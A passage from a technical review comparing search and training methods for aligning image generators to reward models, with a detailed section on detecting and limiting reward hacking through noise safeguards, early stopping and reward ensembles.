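| Best-of-200 | 6.35 | 1.54 | 6.80 | 1.67 |
| SES | 6.55 | 1.62 | 7.03 | 1.79 |

Zero-order search did worse than best-of-n in every column. Ma and colleagues found the same with FLUX.1-dev and about 96 images per prompt. When the search used ImageReward, a separate vision-language model rated the results 87.1 out of 100 for best-of-n, 86.2 for zero-order search, and 84.3 without any search. A gradient-free search that changes the noise step by step therefore needs well-chosen steps to beat independent draws at this budget.

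Further tests of SES on SDXL support the low-frequency explanation. The full method reached an aesthetic score of 6.49, compared with 5.96 when the same algorithm searched all of the noise, 5.84 when it searched the fine detail, and 5.66 when it searched a random subspace of the same size as the coarse pattern. Drawing coarse patterns at random and keeping the best image gave 6.28, even though 255 of every 256 numbers stayed fixed. This was almost as good as best-of-200 with entirely new noise, which gave 6.35.

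SES can also save time by scoring rough drafts. For SDXL, using a distilled model to generate each draft in four steps cut search time by about 85%, and SES still beat other methods that used the same drafts. But the main comparison includes no gradient method, so it doesn't show whether SES could match one.

### Gradient and gradient-free search on one-step generators

ZeNO, the method from *Gradient-Free Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Generative Models*, has faced a gradient method directly. In each round it generates N images from slightly changed copies of the noise, z_i = √(1 − β) · z + √β · ξ_i, and then updates

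z ← √(1 − β) · z + √β · ε + η · (1/N) · Σ (r_i − r̄) · ξ_i

Here β = 0.01, ξ_i and ε are random Gaussian noise, r_i is the score of image i, r̄ is the average score of the N images, and η is the step size. The sum moves z towards changes that scored above average. The rest of the formula keeps z distributed like ordinary noise, and ZeNO also rescales z to its usual length after each update.

ZeNO generates 3,200 images per result, 16 in each of 200 rounds. At that budget with SDXL-Turbo, it raised PickScore from 21.65 to 23.43. Best-of-n reached 23.08, and ψ-Sampler, which uses the reward's gradient, reached 23.35. The ZeNO paper matched only the number of generator calls, so ψ-Sampler scored slightly lower than ZeNO despite using extra computation for backward passes.

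Another gradient method, ORIGEN, scored 21.50, below the unmodified generator. ψ-Sampler did well with the same generator and reward, so ORIGEN's low score is probably due more to unsuitable settings than to a general weakness of gradient methods.

At a smaller budget, the ranking reverses. *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models*, the paper that introduced LeNO, compares search with learned noise corrections on SDXL-Turbo:

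| Method | Uses reward gradient? | Evaluations per image | Aesthetic | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 | 5.34 | 21.93 | 0.76 |
| Best-of-n | No | 800 | 5.71 | 22.99 | 1.20 |
| ZeNO | No | 800 | 5.75 | 23.04 | 1.26 |
| ψ-Sampler | Yes | 800 | 5.95 | 23.18 | 1.42 |
| HyperNoise | In training | 2 | 5.38 | 21.95 | 0.94 |
| LeNO | No | 2 | 5.46 | 22.72 | 1.02 |
| LeNO with best-of-50 | No | 100 | 5.95 | 23.19 | 1.44 |

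At 800 evaluations, ψ-Sampler scores higher than ZeNO on all three rewards. The LeNO paper counts generator evaluations but doesn't specify whether these include backward passes. If it uses the same counting method as the ZeNO paper, which comes from the same research group, ψ-Sampler used the equivalent of at least 1,600 evaluations.

Together, the two papers are consistent with Ma and colleagues' result. The gradient makes a search improve faster at first, but a good gradient-free method can catch up with enough evaluations. The unmodified scores differ slightly between the papers, so the exact point where it catches up is uncertain.

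Best-of-n can still perform best when the reward gives no partial credit. The ZeNO paper also used GenEval's checks as the reward, which rules out gradient methods. On counting prompts, ZeNO raised SDXL-Turbo's score from 0.51 to 0.96, slightly ahead of best-of-n at 0.93. On prompts about object position, best-of-n reached 0.90 and ZeNO only 0.68. If every nearby image has the objects in the wrong places, the scores don't show which way to move, and drawing a new sample is more useful.

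### The cost of learning a correction

LeNO's correction adds one network pass per image. If we again assume that the scores for each prompt are roughly normal, LeNO's gain roughly matches that of best-of-4 sampling on the aesthetic score, best-of-20 on ImageReward and best-of-65 on PickScore.

Training used at least 5,000 updates with 16 prompts each and 32 images per prompt, or about 2.6 million scored images. This gives very different break-even points for different uses:

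| LeNO replaces | Evaluations saved per image | Images needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 (aesthetic score) | 2 | 1.3 million |
| Best-of-20 (ImageReward) | 18 | 140,000 |
| Best-of-65 (PickScore) | 63 | 41,000 |
| An 800-evaluation search, by LeNO with best-of-50 | 700 | 3,700 |

The true numbers are somewhat higher because this calculation omits the compute used to update the correction network. If an 800-evaluation search also needs backward passes, the last break-even point is lower. In general, training a correction makes most sense for users who would otherwise run a long search for every image.

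The break-even point is much lower for protein structures, because the folding test that scores a structure takes far longer than generating it. ZeNO needed 480 scores per structure, while LeNO needed about 36,000 scores for all of its training, so LeNO breaks even after about 75 structures.

The results were also similar. For the larger of two generators, 42% of LeNO's structures passed the folding test, compared with 40% of ZeNO's and 29% without either method. But ZeNO's structures were closer to their predicted folds on average, with an error of 2.60 ångströms compared with 2.95 for LeNO.

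### Results on measures outside the reward

Gradient search looks less impressive when the evaluation metric isn't part of the reward. In Eyring and colleagues' GenEval comparison, SD-Turbo scored 0.63 with ReNO, which took 20 seconds, and 0.60 with best-of-50, which took half as long. Best-of-100 would take about as long as ReNO and score about 0.61, if GenEval improves in proportion to the reward. For SANA-Sprint, the same calculation gives 0.80 for best-of-100, compared with 0.81 for ReNO.

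The gradient's large lead on the aesthetic score shrinks to 0.01 or 0.02 on GenEval, a benchmark that neither method optimised. GenEval may understate the benefit, since it doesn't measure visual appeal. But DTO showed a similar pattern with Stable Diffusion 3, raising HPSv2 by 14 points with no significant advantage over best-of-10 on ImageReward.

Search can compete with training on GenEval. Diffusion-DPO trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected images. According to figures collected in the LeNO paper, it raised SDXL's score from 0.55 to 0.59 without slowing generation. ReNO on the smaller SD-Turbo beat that score without training, but took about 20 seconds per image, compared with 7 for SDXL.

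A newer generator can be a better choice than either method. In the same figures, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium scores 0.70 in 4.4 seconds and SANA-Sprint scores 0.67 in 0.2 seconds, both without search or further training.

Compute used for search can also replace some of the compute used for a larger generator. Ma and colleagues compared the large FLUX.1-dev with the much smaller PixArt-Σ. With a short search, PixArt-Σ matched FLUX's average ImageReward score of 0.97 using about 9% of the computation that FLUX needs for one image. PixArt-Σ also got a higher rating from the vision-language model, but search doesn't account for the whole lead, because PixArt-Σ was already slightly ahead without it.

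### Using both

Search also works on a trained model, so users can combine the two. Ye and colleagues ran SES on SDXL after Diffusion-DPO training. PickScore was 21.76 for the original model, 22.48 after training and 23.94 after training and search.

In the main experiment, however, SES reached 23.97 on SDXL without any preference training. ImageReward was also nearly the same, 1.61 with training and 1.62 without. This comparison is rough because the unmodified model's scores differ between the two experiments, but it suggests that Diffusion-DPO adds little to a 200-image search. A different training method, SPO, did help, and combining it with SES gave a PickScore of 24.35 and an aesthetic score of 6.78, compared with 6.55 for SES alone.

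LeNO with best-of-50 is a stronger example of combining training and search. Training gives every draw a better starting point, and selection then picks the best. The 50 candidates can also run in parallel, whereas ψ-Sampler and ZeNO make their updates one after another.

### Choosing a method

The evidence supports the following order of decisions.

1. **Set a baseline.** Try a newer generator, then best-of-n with 10 to 50 images. Both are simple, and best-of-n works with any reward. Judge the results by a measure that isn't part of the reward, because a more complex method may improve little else.

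2. **Check what the gradient can reach.** If a service returns only finished images, best-of-n is the only option. If the user can set the noise but the reward isn't differentiable, SES and ZeNO are good candidates for rewards that change gradually. Best-of-n is safer for pass-or-fail rewards. For training, the corresponding choices are LeNO and reinforcement learning.

3. **Count the images for each reward.** Estimate N = T/(s − a) using the training and search times on the hardware available. Training has to reach this number before the reward changes, since a new reward usually means training again. It also has to cover the prompts that people will actually use.

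4. **Check the time limit for one image.** If users expect an image within a second, only a trained generator or a learned correction will do. Best-of-n suits a limit of several seconds, especially with several GPUs. ReNO needs about 20 seconds or more, and noise optimisation through a 50-step chain usually takes minutes.

5. **Check the memory.** Gradient-free search needs no more memory than ordinary generation. ReNO and DNO need about 15 GB with the smaller Stable Diffusion models, and larger generators need more. Fine-tuning may require several GPUs, although the LeNO experiments used cards with 24 GB.

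For example, an illustrator who makes 40 images for each of four clients, with a different reward for each client, would need about 13 hours of GPU time with DNO at five minutes per image. Training a model for each client with AlignProp would take 48 hours in total. A company that makes 10,000 images with one fixed reward would need 35 days of GPU time with DNO, but less than 18 hours with AlignProp, including image generation.

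## Detecting and limiting reward hacking

A higher score justifies extra computation only if the image improves too. Noise optimisation can raise the score without improving the image, either because the noise leaves the region in which the generator works properly or because the reward model scores a plausible image too highly. A safeguard against one of these failures may not help with the other.

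### Atypical noise and misjudged images

The generator learned from Gaussian noise. If a search moves z to values that a Gaussian almost never produces, the network's predictions become unreliable. Tang and colleagues call the result out-of-distribution reward hacking. They produced it by optimising Stable Diffusion 1.5 for brightness, the average value of all pixels, with the prompt "black duck". After about 20 gradient steps, the duck looked blue and their measure of how typical the noise is had fallen almost to zero. After 50 steps, the duck was white.

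They also gave the generator deliberately atypical noise. An array of zeros has the highest density under a Gaussian, but real draws never come near it, and the resulting image showed nothing recognisable. An array with one quarter repeated four times has about the same norm as a real draw, but it also produced a poor image.

A reward model can also score an ordinary-looking image wrongly. The LAION aesthetic predictor ignores the prompt, so it can give a high score even if the subject disappears. In *MIRA*, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) prompted Stable Diffusion 1.5 for a fly and optimised the aesthetic score with DNO. Even with DNO's own safeguard for the noise, the resulting image scored highly but contained no fly. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which introduced DDPO, gives an example from fine-tuning. The reward came from a vision-language model that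 checked whether an image showed the right number of animals, and the generator learned to write the number into the picture.

Some cases combine the two failures. Ye and colleagues ran 30 steps of DNO on SDXL with PickScore as the reward. In four examples, the score rose by 3.0 to 3.8 points while unnatural fine patterns spread across the images. They classify this as out-of-distribution hacking and compare the patterns to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network misjudge them. But the patterns raise the score only because PickScore misjudges them, so the reward model's errors also contribute.

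This seems to conflict with the same paper's finding that high-frequency changes to the initial noise hardly affect the image. The likely explanation is that DNO also changes the noise added in the last sampling steps, which gets little further denoising. The evidence consists of example images, so it doesn't show how often the patterns appear.

### Keeping the noise at its usual length

A Gaussian array with d entries has a length close to √d, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 however large d is. For the 16,384 entries of Stable Diffusion's noise, that length is 128.0. ReNO's safeguard adds the log-likelihood of the length to the reward:

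K(z) = (d − 1) · ln‖z‖ − ½‖z‖²

K is largest when ‖z‖² = d − 1, so following its gradient lengthens noise that is too short and shortens noise that is too long. Eyring and colleagues illustrate the effect with a reward for a single colour. The car changed colour first, then the background began to change, but the image did not become solid red or blue.

The penalty does not depend on how the entries are arranged. *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation* (Hwang and Sung, 2026) starts from a noise array that visibly contains the letter A. Rescaling can give the array the right length without removing the letter.

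The length is also a poor measure of how far the noise has moved. Suppose a search shifts every starting noise by 10 in one fixed direction. The average squared length rises from 16,384 to 16,484, so the typical length goes from 128.0 to 128.4. That increase of 0.4 is less than the normal spread of 0.7, and it lowers K by only about 0.15, yet the noise distribution has moved by 50 nats. A norm check therefore can't bound how far the output distribution has moved.

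### Testing the mean and covariance

DNO's safeguard examines more than the length:

1. Shuffle the entries of z and cut them into m short vectors of k entries each. With k = 2, an array of 16,384 entries gives 8,192 vectors.
2. Average the vectors. For real noise the average is close to zero. Call its length M₁.
3. Compute the covariance of the vectors, which for real noise is close to the identity matrix. Call the size of the difference M₂.
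4. Convert M₁ and M₂ into upper bounds, p₁ and p₂, on the probability that Gaussian noise would deviate this much. For the mean, p₁ = 2 · exp(−m · M₁²/(2k)), or 1 if that is smaller.
5. Repeat with 100 random shuffles. The smallest bound serves as a warning signal. During optimisation, add the average of ln p₁ + ln p₂, multiplied by a weight, to the reward.

Tang and colleagues tested this with rewards that contradict the prompt, such as brightness for black animals and darkness for white ones. The safeguard slowed the search slightly, but the images matched their prompts better throughout the run. Vectors of one entry worked less well than vectors of two because covariance can't be measured from single entries. Vectors of 100 entries also did poorly.

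With the aesthetic score, HPSv2 and PickScore, the noise became atypical much more slowly than in the brightness experiments, and Tang and colleagues reduced the safeguard's weight from 1 to 0.1. They suggest that the aesthetic predictor already gives low scores to badly broken images. The brightness experiments therefore exaggerate how much the safeguard helps with ordinary preference rewards.

### Projecting onto a white spectrum

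Shuffling discards the spatial layout of the noise, which the generator uses. Hwang and Sung preserve the layout by working with frequencies. A Fourier transform splits an array into waves, and in Gaussian noise every frequency has the same expected strength, which is why engineers call such noise white. Their method changes the reward gradient before each update:

1. Apply the Fourier transform to the gradient and keep the independent half of the coefficients.
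2. Group the coefficients into blocks of 16 neighbouring frequencies.
3. In each block, change the magnitudes as little as possible so that they add up to 14.2 and their squares add up to 16. These are the expected values for Gaussian noise.
4. Keep each wave's phase, which determines its position, transform back, and pass the result to the optimiser.

After this projection, no coefficient can exceed 2.68, so no single wave can dominate an update. The projection hardly changes real noise. In a million random arrays, the cosine between the original and projected versions was never below 0.988. The projection takes 0.04% of the running time with FLUX.

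The following illustration applies the three kinds of check to shifts of length 10. Applying any of these shifts to every starting noise moves the noise distribution by 50 nats.

| Direction of the shift | Length | DNO's tests | Spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every entry rises equally | Normal | Abnormal | Abnormal |
| Top half rises, bottom half falls | Normal | Normal | Abnormal |
| Random direction | Normal | Normal | Normal |

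If every entry rises equally, each rises by only 0.08, but the change is visible in the average, and p₁ falls to about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. If half the entries fall instead, the average stays at zero and shuffling removes the pattern, but one Fourier coefficient grows to about 6. If the shift is in a random direction, it is spread over thousands of coefficients, and none of them changes noticeably.

No test that examines noise arrays individually can detect a loss of diversity among them. If a search turned every starting noise into the same ordinary-looking array, each result would pass every check, but the generator would make only one image for the prompt.

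Hwang and Sung tested their method on FLUX-schnell with the aesthetic score as the reward and PickScore as a check. In these experiments they projected the noise itself as well as the gradient.

| Safeguard | Iterations | Time | Aesthetic score | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0 | – | 5.99 | 21.9 |
| ReNO's length penalty | 200 | 232 s | 7.06 | 21.9 |
| DNO's tests | 200 | 255 s | 7.02 | 21.8 |
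| White-spectrum projection | 60 | 70 s | 7.12 | 22.0 |
| White-spectrum projection | 200 | 232 s | 8.91 | 22.0 |

At an aesthetic score of about 7.1, all three safeguards give nearly the same PickScore, so the projection's main benefit up to that point is speed. After that, the aesthetic score rises another 1.8 points without lowering PickScore. This is good evidence that the images didn't deteriorate, but PickScore also hardly improved despite a gain of almost three aesthetic points.

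### Penalising changes in the image

Zhai and colleagues argue that limits on the noise can't be enough, because a tiny change in the noise can produce a very different image. They show examples of this and prove it for a toy process, x_{t−1} = θ · x_t + ε_t, where ε_t is random noise with variance σ². With θ above 1 and many steps, the KL divergence between the outputs from two starting points approaches

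(θ² − 1)/(2σ²) · (z₁ − z₂)²

Since θ can be arbitrarily large, a small distance between z₁ and z₂ doesn't guarantee that their outputs are close. A trained generator has a fixed sensitivity, though, so the proof doesn't show how serious the problem is in practice. The proof also doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality used for HyperNoise, because that inequality compares the images from two distributions of noise, while the proof uses the toy process to compare two individual starting points.

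Their method, MIRA, adds a penalty based on the sampling run. For each run, it computes

S = Σ_t σ_t² · ‖s(x_t)‖²

where s is the network's noise prediction, rescaled to estimate the gradient of the log-density. MIRA records this sum once for the original noise, as S₀. At each iteration it then takes a gradient step to increase r − β · (S₀ − S), where β sets the strength of the penalty.

Zhai and colleagues derive S₀ − S as an approximation to an upper bound on the KL divergence between the new and the original images. The approximation is rough, because S₀ − S can be negative, unlike a KL divergence. They also optimise the noise at every step in their experiments. With all the noise fixed, each run gives a single image, so there is no distribution to compare. The penalty is best understood as a heuristic, to be judged by its experimental results.

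The main experiments on the aesthetic score used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the names of 45 animals. GPT-4o chose between each optimised image and an unoptimised one.

| Method | Time per image | Aesthetic score | Wins against the unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 s | 5.37 | – |
| Best-of-50 | 1.6 min | 6.11 | 25 of 45 |
| DNO | 5 min | 9.04 | 19 of 45 |
| MIRA | 5 min | 5.65 | 27 of 45 |

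GPT-4o, the judge, did not prefer DNO's images despite their much higher scores. With 45 comparisons, chance alone can easily produce anything from 16 to 29 wins, so none of these results establishes a preference. GPT-4o also had instructions to mark down vivid colours and extreme sharpening, which are typical of DNO's images.

A study with 100 volunteers is more convincing. They preferred MIRA to DNO in 80% of comparisons when both methods optimised the aesthetic score, but in only 56% with SDXL and HPSv2, possibly because HPSv2 takes the prompt into account, so optimising it does less damage.

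MIRA avoids the damage largely because it raises the reward less. Its aesthetic score rose by 0.28, less than half the gain from best-of-50, which took a third of the time. When Zhai and colleagues gave MIRA and best-of-50 equal time, GPT-4o preferred MIRA in 53% of cases, which is practically a tie. Against DAS with eight chains, MIRA won only 38% of cases.

### Stopping early and combining rewards

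The simplest safeguard is to stop optimizing sooner. Eyring and colleagues recommend no more than about 50 iterations and warn against searching for the best possible noise, since it may be an adversarial example. In the four DNO examples from Ye and colleagues, more than half of the gain in PickScore came in the first five of 30 steps, so stopping early can keep most of the gain.

A safeguard more elaborate than early stopping should therefore do better than an ordinary run stopped at the same score. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not do so in language models. For images, Tang and colleagues picked pairs with almost equal brightness or darkness scores, one made with their safeguard and one without. The animals made with the safeguard were more likely to have the right colour, but the published comparison consists of a few pictures. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that stopping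 sooner, like their penalty, would improve the match with the prompt and lower the reward.

Optimising several rewards at once helps if their errors differ, because an image that exploits one reward model then gains little from the others. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports a benefit in language models, and ReNO combines four scores for this reason. However, three of those four are versions of CLIP, so an error in the features they share could raise all three scores together. The fourth, ImageReward, is more independent.

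A search can also leave part of the noise unchanged. SES keeps the fine detail of the initial noise fixed, so it can't add high-frequency patterns there. Ye and colleagues optimised one reward at a time and report that SES generally beat the other search methods on the rewards that weren't being optimised too. A search restricted in this way can still exploit a reward model through composition or colour, which depend on the coarse pattern.

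### Do frozen weights prevent hacking?

Eyring and colleagues argue that a well-calibrated generator with frozen weights should not produce hacked images as long as the noise stays close to its usual distribution. This is a good reason not to expect broken images, because the generator could have made the same images anyway from ordinary noise. But the reward model may still overrate some of them.

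Best-of-n can lead to reward hacking even though it leaves the weights frozen and draws every noise array from the correct distribution. Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall as n grew. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which such a decline is inevitable and proposes HedgeTune, a method for choosing how strongly to optimise. For image generators, Ma and colleagues found that random search over the noise also overfits the model that scores the images.

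Gradient search can fail much more visibly. When Zhai and colleagues used DNO to optimise for darkness, the images became almost completely black and no longer showed the animal named in the prompt. Optimising for small JPEG files left a nearly blank image. The model's weights were frozen in both cases.

Fine-tuning removes the limited protection that frozen weights offer, because it can teach the generator to make images that no starting noise would have produced before. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* describes a model that was rewarded for images that compress poorly and eventually produced high-frequency noise with no recognisable content. The solid red images from direct fine-tuning for redness and the grid-like artefacts from Flow-GRPO, both described earlier, are further examples. The damage also lasts longer than that from a bad starting noise, because the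 changed weights affect every later image rather than just one.

### What happens to variety

Hacking can also make images more alike, even if each one looks good on its own. The results depend on the method:

- **Random search.** Ma and colleagues found that it reduced variety as it overfitted the scoring model.
- **Gradient search.** ReNO made SD-Turbo's images slightly more varied, as described earlier. Hwang and Sung measured 1,125 optimised images with the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct images in a set. It was 6.97, against 6.42 for unoptimised images from the same noise. Another measure, the Inception Score, fell slightly from 22.3 to 21.1.
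- **Search with several chains.** Ye and colleagues found that particle methods lost variety early, because copying the best chains leaves few distinct ones. SES kept more variety at similar aesthetic scores.
- **Training.** Both HyperNoise and long fine-tuning on the aesthetic score reduced variety, as described earlier.

A plausible explanation is that a short gradient search stays near its starting point, so different starting points still lead to different images. Random search chooses from the whole distribution and can pick the same favoured type of image each time. Training applies one set of weights to every starting point, so a single style can dominate more easily.

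### How to check a method

A user can test for both failures before relying on a search or a trained model:

1. **Save the whole path.** Choose prompts that represent the intended use and fix the seeds. Save the images before optimisation and after, say, 5, 10, 20 and 50 iterations. For a trained model, save checkpoints and generate from the same seeds each time.

2. **Score the images with measures outside the reward.** At least one should not build on CLIP. GenEval's object detector is suitable for objects, counts and positions. A second preference model is useful but can share the first one's errors.

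3. **Plot every score against the distance moved.** For noise optimisation, use ‖z − z₀‖, where z₀ is the starting noise. Two unrelated arrays of 16,384 entries are about 181 apart, which gives a sense of scale. This distance is not a KL divergence, but it shows more than the length of z does. For best-of-n, use the KL formula, and for a trained model, an estimate of its KL divergence. If the target score keeps rising after the other scores have levelled off or fallen, stop at the point where they part.

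4. **Ask people.** Show the optimised and original images side by side in random order, together with the prompt. Ask separately which image looks better and which matches the prompt, because an image like the missing fly could win on looks alone. Detecting a true preference of 60% reliably takes about 200 independent comparisons.

5. **Compare images across seeds.** Generate 20 to 50 images for each of several prompts and measure their average similarity before and after optimisation. This can reveal a collapse that looks harmless in any single image.

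6. **Inspect the noise.** Check its length, mean and spectrum. An abnormal result suggests that the search has left the generator's usual range, and a projection or a smaller step may help. If the noise looks normal but people dislike the images, the reward is the likelier cause, and changing or combining rewards is a better remedy.

Other reward models are an imperfect check in step 2. If PickScore falls while the aesthetic score rises, the aesthetic predictor may be wrong, or the two models may reflect different tastes. Gao and colleagues' gold-model design avoids this ambiguity by training the proxy on the gold model's choices. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* explains that the gold model is usually much larger than the proxy, to mimic how human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

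None of the noise-optimisation studies discussed here repeats that design with image gradients, so they don't show where the gold score would peak for a search that follows the reward model's gradient, or how steeply it would fall afterwards.
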